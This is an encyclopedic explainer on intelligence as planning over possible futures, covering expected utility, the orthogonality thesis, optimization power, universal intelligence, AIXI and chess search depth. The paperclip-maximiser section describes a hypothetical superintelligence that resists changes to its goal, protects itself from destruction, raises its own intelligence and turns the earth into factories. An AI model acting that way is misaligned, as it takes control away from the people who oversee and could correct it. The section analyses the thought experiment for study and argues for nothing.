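# Intelligence as search over possible futures, and whether capability can be separated from terminal goals

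## What does it mean to call intelligence a search over possible futures?

In decision theory and artificial-intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to what it expects them to bring about, such as a person, a chess program or a delivery robot. One influential account of intelligence describes this choice as a search. The agent considers the futures its actions could lead to, ranks them, and takes the action that leads to the one it ranks highest. On this account, an agent is more intelligent the further ahead it can look and the more accurately it predicts those futures. The search does not determine the ranking, and several philosophers and AI researchers have concluded that great intelligence could serve almost any goal, including cruel or pointless ones. Others think this conclusion rests on a mistaken view of how minds work.

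### One plan, taken apart

Suppose Ana wants to have dinner with a friend in the next town. It is 17:30, the train leaves at 18:00, and the station is a twenty-minute walk away.

The *world state* is a description of everything that matters to the problem at one moment. For Ana, that means where she is, what time it is, whether she has a ticket and whether the train is running. An *action* is anything she can do that may change the state, such as setting off on foot or waiting for the bus. To choose between actions, she has to predict what each would lead to. Her *world model* is whatever she uses to make those predictions, such as memory, a timetable or a feel for the traffic. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, defines the term in the same way for machines, as something that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. It defines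 an agent as something that selects actions in view of an objective.

Prediction alone does not tell Ana what to do. She also needs a ranking of the ways in which the evening could turn out. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Say that dinner on time gets 1 and dinner an hour late, after the next train, gets 0.4. Ana reckons that she has a 90 per cent chance of catching the 18:00 if she walks, and 60 per cent if she waits for the bus. She can now multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

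- walking: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94
- bus: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

So she walks. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the probability of *o* given *a* times the utility of *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

and the rule is to take the action with the largest sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher whose essays supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, set out the same rule in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In that essay the choice is whether to give a sister with pneumonia penicillin. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not, and with survival at 1 and death at 0 those figures are also the expected utilities. Yudkowsky is clear that nobody could run a real mind this way, because the list of possible action sequences grows far too fast. The formula earns its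 place by keeping two things apart: P holds what the agent believes about the world, and U holds what it prefers.

So far Ana has thought about a single step. Suppose the ticket machine at the station takes only cash and she has none. If she considers only the next move, walking straight to the station looks fine. If she considers three (walk, buy a ticket, board), she sees the problem in time to stop at a cash machine on the way. The number of steps ahead that an agent considers before it acts is its *planning depth*. Planning further ahead helps little if the agent's predictions are inaccurate. If Ana used last year's timetable, she could plan her evening to the minute and still miss the train.

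By now she wants cash, a ticket and a seat on the 18:00. These are *instrumental goals*, things an agent wants because they help it reach something else. The dinner is her *terminal goal*, which she wants for its own sake; other writers call this a final goal or a terminal value. If her friend cancels the dinner, she will no longer want the ticket.

Instrumental goals also change with beliefs. If Ana hears that the railway has replaced the train with a coach, she will want to take the coach instead, though her utility function has not changed. Yudkowsky similarly notes that someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to administer it. A better-informed agent will therefore have different instrumental goals, so the dispute about intelligence and goals concerns only terminal goals. People find it hard to tell their own instrumental and terminal goals apart.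 A person may campaign for a gun ban to reduce crime, and realise only on reflection that reducing crime is itself a means to longer and happier lives.

### The two claims

The first claim is that intelligence is how deeply and accurately an agent plans over possible futures. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a standard wording, taking intelligence to be something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky describes planning as hitting tiny targets in a huge search space, as when a chess player has to find the few winning lines among all the legal ones. Someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue cannot predict the final position, but can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. The more intelligent an agent is, the higher we should expect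 the outcome to rank in its own preferences, and there are ways to turn that expectation into a measurement.

Depth and accuracy belong together in this claim because an agent that can achieve longer sequences of goals must have a more accurate model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves this using a procedure that recovers the model from the agent's choices alone. For an agent that can achieve only one-step goals, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the model.

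This is a narrow sense of the word "intelligence", distinct from IQ, consciousness and wisdom. IQ scores compare people on tests, and a chess program that could not take such a test may still plan very well within its domain. The definition also leaves open whether a skilled planner is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes between asking whether a goal is worth pursuing at all, which is wisdom, and working within a given goal, which is intelligence.

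The second claim, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any terminal goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. There are some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis has weaker and stronger versions, but in all of them intelligence alone does not determine an agent's goals.

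### Why the first claim seems to support the second

A pickpocket who targets passengers on the 18:00 train has to solve the same problem as Ana, with the same walk, timetable and cash-only ticket machine. A railway enthusiast who hopes to photograph the engine can also use most of her plan. Replacing Ana's utility function with either of theirs changes neither the probabilities in her world model nor the procedure that compares the plans. The utility function U is an input to the formula, and the search method does not specify what it must contain.

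*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, defines a general-purpose search as one that takes in any goal from some broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it. Such a search is *retargetable*, meaning that whoever runs it can pass in a different goal and get a different plan. Route-finding programs work this way, since they accept any starting point and destination on the map. Wentworth also gives a reason to expect capable planners in general to be retargetable. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle does well to look first for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of search problem with a different destination. A planner that breaks large problems into smaller ones therefore has to handle many temporary goals. If it can work towards whatever instrumental goal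 it needs at the moment, it is hard to see why it could not also work towards an unusual terminal goal.

A second line of support starts from how one would assess an agent's performance. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting and steering. Predictions are checked against what happens, so two agents with the same information who both become very good at forecasting tomorrow's sky will converge on similar forecasts. Steering has no such common answer, so greater skill does not bring agents to the same goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and still want different sides to win.

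Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states roughly that an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function. One can grade the probabilities for accuracy, but the theorem sets no comparable standard for the content of the utility function.

### The paperclip maximiser

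The standard illustration of the second claim comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have as its sole goal "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Bostrom imagines well-meaning programmers creating such a machine by making a serious mistake in the design of its goal system. The machine then turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

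This machine's terminal goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and everything else it does is instrumental. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* page, it would raise its own intelligence because more intelligence means more paperclips. It would also protect itself, without any fear of death, because it could not make paperclips if it were destroyed.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky tests whether such an agent is coherent by imagining an alien that credibly promises humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce more, since these are ordinary factual questions. They would also remember to eat, and would do whatever research promised better factories. Yudkowsky argues that if people can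 answer these questions for pay, an agent could answer them simply because it wants paperclips.

Some critics reply that devotion to paperclips is hardly a sign of intelligence. If they are using "intelligence" to include good judgement about ends, they are talking about wisdom, and a machine that can convert a planet into factories is no less powerful for lacking it. A more serious reply accepts Bostrom's definition but holds that an agent with such a rigid goal would plan badly. No definition can settle that objection, because it is a claim about how capable planners have to work.

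### Why the support is not proof

If an agent's search procedure stores its ranking of futures in a separate place, someone could put a different ranking there. The argument from search does not show that every intelligent agent is built this way. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, as one might define an engine as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, however it does so. They accept that real AI systems need not have distinct modules for predicting and steering. Good prediction even requires some steering, since a physicist who wants better forecasts has to design experiments and find stronger magnets if the first ones are too weak. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not establish that the ranking is stored separately either, because it describes an efficient agent's choices and not the internal parts that produce them.

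Some things reach goals without searching. Richard Kennaway made this objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008), citing a thermostat and a simulated robot that hunts for food particles without planning, predicting or remembering anything. After ten years of catching the 18:00, Ana may also walk to the station out of habit, even on a public holiday. Her habit serves a purpose, but it contains no ranking of possible evenings that could be swapped for a different ranking.

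Even when people plan, they may not have a single ranking of outcomes to plan by. Bostrom observed in a 2003 paper that people have competing drives that shift with their condition, so there is often no obvious way to identify a person's top goal, and there may not be one. The paper also argues that a superintelligence would keep its goal, but for this reason Bostrom limited that argument to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal.

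*Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to redirect a small agent, which had learned by trial and error in a toy world, by altering the information about goals inside it. The paper concludes that the agent had reflexes that could be at least partly retargeted, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. One small agent shows little about more capable ones, but it does show that competent behaviour can occur without a goal that an experimenter can simply replace.

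Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, fit this description poorly for another reason. They first learn to predict text, and Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, compares a model at that stage to an author. To continue a story in which David must decide whether to write a friend a good reference, the model has to represent what David wants. Wants are therefore part of the model's representation of its characters, and nobody has written down a separate ranking for it to follow.

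The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so none of these cases refutes it. Yudkowsky states it as the claim that at least one suitable agent exists in the space of possible designs, and he grants that some designs cannot take some goals. Bostrom adds that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible and still be very hard to build. To refute the thesis, a critic has to show that no agent with a separable ranking could be highly intelligent.

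In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) starts from the number of futures that a planner would have to examine. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves, and the world outside chess is far less orderly. An agent that first built a neutral model of its situation and then scored every path against its utility function would never finish. Heylighen argues that living things cope because their values direct attention to what is relevant before any deliberate planning begins. Language models cope, in his view, because they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge, and so go straight to plausible next steps. He concludes that an agent whose values were moved out of its thinking and into a separate utility function would lose its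 ability to ignore irrelevant possibilities, which are nearly all of them.

The number of possible paths is a strong argument against exhaustive search, but a weaker one against planners in general, since they need not examine every path. Wentworth points out that people planning a trip to the shops start from the tightest constraint, perhaps a full diary, and fit the rest around it, rather than listing possible trips and scoring them. That shortcut works equally well for arranging a holiday or a visit to the cinema, because it depends on how busy the person is and little on the purpose of the outing. If most shortcuts are like this, an agent could keep them when its terminal goal changed. But changing the goal would also damage the agent's ability to plan if Heylighen is right that the most important shortcuts are themselves values.

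## How does such a search work, and how can its power be measured?

A planner can cope with an enormous number of possible futures by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and estimating how good each resulting situation is. Chess programs have used versions of this method, called depth-limited search, for decades.

### Searching to a fixed depth

The agent starts from the current world state and proceeds as follows:

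1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. It uses its world model to predict the state that each action leads to, then repeats both steps from each of those states until it reaches its planning depth.
3. It gives each of the last states a score.
4. It passes the scores back towards the present. Each earlier state takes the best score among the states the agent could move to from it, since the agent will be free to choose when it gets there. The agent then takes the first action on the path to the best score.

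The game or journey is usually not over when the search stops, so the score in step 3 comes from an *evaluation function*, a quick estimate of how good a state is. A simple chess program might add up the value of the pieces on each side. If V<sub>*d*</sub>(*s*) is the value of state *s* when the agent looks *d* steps beyond it, the whole procedure is:

V<sub>0</sub>(*s*) = E(*s*)

V<sub>*d*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> V<sub>*d*−1</sub>(T(*s*, *a*))

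Here E is the evaluation function, T(*s*, *a*) is the state that the world model predicts after action *a* in state *s*, and max<sub>*a*</sub> takes the highest value across all available actions. When an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their values, weighted by probability, as Ana did with her trains. In a game such as chess, the program assumes that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

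Suppose an agent visits a market to trade paperclips and postage stamps. It has time for one stall, where it makes a first trade and then chooses between two further offers.

| Stall | Holdings after the first trade | Holdings after the second trade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 clips, 2 stamps | 6 clips, 2 stamps *or* 4 clips, 9 stamps |
| B | 1 clip, 1 stamp | 12 clips, 0 stamps *or* 3 clips, 3 stamps |

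An agent that wants as many clips as possible and looks one step ahead picks stall A, which would leave it with 5 clips, over stall B, which would leave it with 1. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds that the best offer at A leaves it with 6 clips and the best at B leaves it with 12, so it picks B. An agent that wants stamps picks A at either depth, because A leaves it with more stamps after both the first trade (2 against 1) and the second (9 against 3).

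Both agents search the same tree with the same procedure, except that step 3 counts clips for one and stamps for the other. The extra step of planning doubled the clip-maximiser's final holdings but made no difference to the stamp-maximiser's, so the benefit of searching deeper can depend on the goal even when the world is the same.

### Keeping the tree small

With *b* actions at each step, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> paths at depth *d*. The market has only 2<sup>2</sup> = 4. A chess program with 30 legal moves at every turn has 900 paths at depth two, 810,000 at depth four and about 656 billion at depth eight. Searching to depth eight at a million positions a second would take more than a week.

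*Pruning* means skipping branches that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the clip-maximiser has been told that its bag holds at most 12 clips. If it happens to check stall B first, it can stop as soon as it finds the offer of 12. Chess programs use a similar trick called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that one reply to its next candidate would win its queen. It can drop that candidate without checking the other replies, because the opponent needs only one good reply. If the program always happens to examine the best moves first, it scores only about 1.6 million positions to reach depth eight, which takes less than two seconds, but pruning saves nothing if it examines them in the worst order.

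Unlike this kind of pruning, stopping early and relying on an evaluation function can change the answer. At depth one, the clip-maximiser chose wrongly because it valued B at the single clip it would hold after trading there. A better evaluation function can partly make up for a shallow search. One that allowed for the generous second offers usually made at B, for example, would have led the clip-maximiser there without any deeper search.

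Evaluation functions also make it harder to swap one goal for another. A rule for guessing how many clips a stall will eventually yield is of little use to someone who wants stamps. The agent can keep its search procedure when its goal changes, but it needs new estimates.

### Optimization power

To compare planners, one needs some way of expressing how good a result each achieved. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Optimization* and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's own preferences. Then count how many are at least as good as the one the agent reached. If there are *N* outcomes in all and *n* of them are at least that good, the agent's *optimization power* is

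log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / *n*)

measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the agent hit a target half the size. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

The market has four final outcomes. When the clip-maximiser looks one step ahead, it goes to stall A and leaves with 6 clips. Two of the four outcomes are at least that good, so it scores log<sub>2</sub>(4/2) = 1 bit. When it looks two steps ahead, it gets the best outcome and scores log<sub>2</sub>(4/1) = 2 bits. The stamp-maximiser scores 2 bits whether it looks one or two steps ahead.

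A single result is weak evidence of skill. An agent that chose its stall and its offer by tossing coins would average about 0.85 bits in this market and would score the full 2 bits a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky therefore also suggests grading the plan instead of the outcome, by the fraction of possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. This requires the agent's utility function and reliable probabilities, whereas the simpler measure requires only a ranking of outcomes.

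The score also depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose the 12 clips at stall B could come in any of five colours, and the clip-maximiser does not care about colour. If each colour counts as a separate outcome, there are eight outcomes, five of which contain 12 clips. The same choice of stall and offer then scores log<sub>2</sub>(8/5), or about 0.68 bits, instead of 2. Giving each colour a fifth of the weight would restore the original score. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this by requiring a *measure* on the outcomes, a rule for how much each one counts, but somebody still has to choose the rule, which is easy for a small market but very hard for something like a person's career.

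Readers of the essay also objected that the measure ignores how hard the target was to find. In a landscape where height stands for preference and there is only one hill, an agent can reach the top by always walking upwards. If there are many hills, the same method will probably leave it stuck on a low one. An agent that finds the highest of many peaks seems more capable, but both agents get the same number of bits if the two landscapes are equally large and their highest peaks equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the result, not the effort, because a problem that is too hard for one kind of mind may be trivial for another.

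It is hard to measure intelligence without accounting for effort. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search usually does best on a measure that ignores time and resources. Another reader asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth, which also lets people bring about unlikely things. For example, a rich collector could send servants to both stalls and buy everything.

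Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, measured by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By this definition, natural selection is not very intelligent. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer could build in 2008, but it took millions of species and an enormous amount of time. Dividing by resources makes sense, but it is unclear how to combine time, money, memory and computing power into a single number.

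### Prediction and steering

The clip-maximiser could have ended up at the wrong stall because it expected the wrong offers, which Yudkowsky and Soares would call a failure of prediction, or because it knew the offers but failed to use that knowledge, which would be a failure of steering.

One can grade predictions without knowing what the predictor wants, but some grading rules reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky and a 20 per cent chance of a grey one. If the score is the probability given to whatever happens, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of blue scores 0.8 on average. If the score is the logarithm of that probability instead, the honest forecast does best on average, and a forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The logarithmic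 rule also gives the same total for one forecast about colour and rain together as for a forecast about colour followed by one about rain given the colour.

To judge how well an agent steers, one has to know its destination. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has made a mistake. Likewise, the stamp-maximiser leaves the market with 4 clips and 9 stamps, which scores 2 bits by its own ranking. Someone who assumed it wanted clips would find three outcomes at least as good and give it only 0.4 bits.

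When an agent's goal is unknown, one can try to infer it from behaviour. This is risky, since one can always invent a goal that makes the behaviour look brilliant. If a coin is tossed 30 times and some hidden mind wanted exactly the resulting sequence, that mind has exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky therefore requires an observer to use some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and some to infer how capable it is, and then to predict further events more accurately as a result. The gain in accuracy has to outweigh the extra complexity of supposing that there is an agent at all. A coin with two heads doesn't meet this requirement, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well as supposing that the coin *wants* to land heads.

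### Universal intelligence

Doing well in one market or one game shows little about how an agent would do elsewhere. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to define a single score that covers every kind of problem. They started with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, found that many of them essentially described an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this idea mathematically.

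In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess.

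The *universal intelligence* of an agent is the total reward it can expect in each environment, added up over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning the rule that sets the probability of each next observation and reward.
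- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The symbol Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> says to add up over all of them.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

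The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every additional bit of program. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits counts for about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be the wrong answer in an IQ test.

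AI researchers commonly shrink each reward according to how far off it is, which in effect gives the agent a planning horizon. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 5 per cent, the agent will not plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon because some task will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for instance, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Their definition instead caps the total reward at 1, which makes a horizon unnecessary.

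Even so, agents that look further ahead tend to score higher. In one of the paper's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down for a much larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except for occasional random moves. One that considers the next two rewards learns to climb, and over those two turns it earns more than five times as much as it would by resting.

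The score also separates general ability from narrow skill. Deep Blue plays superb chess but can do nothing else, and chess has little weight in the score because it takes a long program to describe. Deep Blue scores below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that learner picks up some of the regularities in many simple environments.

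### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Hutter had earlier described the agent that maximises this score and named it AIXI. If *x<sub>k</sub>* stands for the observation and reward that the agent receives at turn *k*, AIXI chooses its action at that turn as follows:

*a<sub>k</sub>* = arg max<sub>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*x<sub>k</sub>*</sub> … max<sub>*a<sub>m</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*x<sub>m</sub>*</sub> (*r<sub>k</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

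This is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a computer program that could be generating the agent's world. The last sum includes only the programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>m</sub>* when given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*. Each program is weighted by 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. This sum is AIXI's world model, and it has the same role as the probabilities in Ana's calculation. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present turn *k* to the last turn considered, *m*.

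Everything further left is a tree search like the one in the market. At each "max" the agent picks its best action, and at each Σ over *x* it averages over what the environment might do in response. The "arg max" at the front means "the action with the highest value". AIXI therefore searches as the clip-maximiser did, but it plans to the final turn and considers every world a program could describe.

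No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that fits the evidence requires knowing what every shorter program outputs, but some programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. Even with perfect weights for the programs, there would be too many futures to compute the averages in practice. A computable variant, AIXItl, limits the programs' length and running time. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* notes that such methods work with any utility function, which is why AIXI is often cited in arguments for the orthogonality thesis.

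### How much do these measures depend on the choices behind them?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so *K* does too. Changing the language, or strictly speaking the *reference machine* that runs the programs, changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of just 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can alter how agents rank, although they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent ones. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine.

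Weighting all environments equally does not solve the problem. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that when all possible problems count equally, no method beats any other on average, and Hibbard proved a result of this kind for a finite version of the measure. An agent is therefore intelligent relative to some assumption about which worlds are likely, and Legg and Hutter base their assumption on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights.

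Legg and Hutter also disagree with Yudkowsky about whether a measure of intelligence should count the resources an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Their convention is more useful in a debate about what powerful agents might do, since an agent's effects on the world depend on what it can achieve, not on how efficiently it does so. However, someone who wants to know how clever an algorithm is has good reason to count the computation it uses.

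Because *K* is uncomputable, nobody can calculate an exact score, and Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes building a practical test not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents on a large random sample of environments, using a complexity measure that is computable because it also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already used such a measure for letter puzzles. It rates the sequence "a, d, g, j", whose next letter is m, at complexity 9, and harder sequences at up to 14. People who took the test got intuitively reasonable scores. But the C-Test tests only prediction, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

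A more important difficulty for the question of goals is that universal intelligence treats every agent as if it wanted reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter admit that a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the world would be more accurate. They fold this system into the environment for simplicity and to stop the agent from awarding itself the maximum reward. An agent that ignores the reward and skilfully pursues something else gets a low score. Gamez (2021) regards this reliance on goals and rewards as a serious problem for universal measures and proposes a measure that uses only the accuracy of a system's predictions. This removes the need to know the goal, but it doesn't measure how well the system steers towards one. Two clip-maximisers could predict the market's offers equally well when asked, but choose different stalls because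 one of them never looks past the first trade.

### Measuring skill without choosing a goal

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor tries to measure an agent's ability to steer the future without favouring any particular goal. In *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, she argues that a paperclip maximiser is not stupid just because it makes few staples. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both want to harness energy, for example from the stars. Harnessing energy is a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning one that helps with almost any terminal goal. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such goals. The word "tends" allows for sound strategies that fail through bad luck.

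With intelligence defined in this way, Taylor suggests working backward to an agent's goals by comparing equally intelligent agents with the same architecture and asking how far the remaining differences in their behavior resemble goals. Her example is an agent that can move from a starting state to either "left" or "right" and then stays there forever. If it assigns a value of 3 to left and 7 to right, it must assign 7 to the start, because it can get 7 from there. An observer can change the 3 or the 7 freely and still have a consistent agent with different preferences, but changing only the value of the start makes the agent inconsistent. In a larger network of states, an arbitrary change of this second kind could make the agent behave wastefully. The utility function is then whatever an observer can alter without making the agent less intelligent, even if it isn't written down anywhere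 inside the agent.

Taylor points out that her measure is not entirely neutral between goals. A very impatient agent will not stop to gather energy, so it scores badly even if it pursues its short-term aims very skillfully. An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible scores even worse. Some goals might also raise the score. For example, an agent that believes in Newtonian physics might want to build arrangements of matter that, unknown to it, are quantum computers. Any test of whether goals and intelligence are independent would have to allow for this, because the definition itself ties some goals to higher or lower intelligence.

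One commenter objected that Taylor's definition works only where an agent acts repeatedly, because an agent answering a single mathematics question has no opportunity to gather resources first. Taylor agreed that one could grade such answers for accuracy. But a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would then look unintelligent, and she wants a measure that identifies capable agents even when their goals differ from the examiner's.

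All these proposals assume there is a single quantity to measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this assumption intelligence realism and give AIXI and universal intelligence as examples. Intelligence pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to a particular body and environment, and that no common scale can rank them. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This works very well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. An octopus does much of its neural processing in its arms, so it is not obvious where to look for a central planner.

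Realists reply that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem of planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists think this shared problem exists only in the description that an outside observer imposes. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The pluralists' doubts are strongest when someone tries to rank an ant against an octopus or a chess program, and much weaker when two agents face the same choices with the same goal, as the two clip-maximisers do, and one ends up with more clips.

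Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, dispenses with goals altogether. The proposed measure, *intelligence density*, is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that a system S can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length of the system's full description, including its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly. A table of all products of two single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log<sub>2</sub>(100)/700, or about 0.01. Extending the table to larger numbers makes the description grow much faster than the logarithm of the number of outputs, and the density falls towards zero. The usual school method of long multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, and those same 800 bits handle numbers of any length.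 For numbers with *n* digits its density is about 6.6*n*/800, which grows without limit. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain when its density grows in this way, and that a lookup table merely memorises.

This gives a clear reason not to call a giant table of answers intelligent, whereas Legg and Hutter would accept it. It is much less informative about planners. The definition does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. If a system generalises without limit but gets things wrong, Choi describes it as poorly calibrated, not unintelligent. An agent that always searched the tree correctly and then took the worst option would have almost the same density as one that took the best. The definition also does not rank the systems that pass. An addition program, a chess engine and a human brain all count as knowing their domains, and the brain's density in any single domain is low because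 it has so much else to store.

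## Does looking further ahead make an agent more capable?

In the market, planning a second step doubled the clip-maximiser's holdings and gained the stamp-maximiser nothing. Board games allow a more general test, because the goal stays the same while an experimenter changes how far a player looks ahead. Researchers usually report the results as *Elo ratings*. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, its expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point, is

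1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent of the available game points, and a player rated 400 points above about 91 per cent. Ratings from different games, or from different groups of opponents, are not comparable.

### More search in chess

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, played it against copies of itself that looked one *ply* (one player's move) further ahead. Each match lasted twenty games. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. By the formula above, those scores correspond to gaps of about 240 and 170 rating points, although twenty games are too few to establish either figure. In a larger set of matches, at four to nine plies, Thompson found that an extra ply raised the rating by less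 once it had passed about 2,000.

The rule of thumb at the time was 100 points for every doubling of speed, or 250 for every extra ply. The two figures agree if one more ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, which is nearly two and a half doublings. On that assumption, four more plies need over 900 times as much computation, so the computation required grows quickly even if each ply adds the same number of points. The gain also shrank over time. *The New Chess World Champion*, an essay written almost 18 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, estimates that a doubling was worth about 50 points a decade before the essay and nearer 30 when it was written.

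A small chess engine from 2026 shows how the gains from more search shrink. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained it from scratch in two and a half days by having it play against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then corrects these guesses. Each "search" follows one line of moves down the tree to a new position, which the network evaluates. The program searches promising lines more often, so some lines run much deeper than others, and the number of searches measures total effort rather than depth.

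| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
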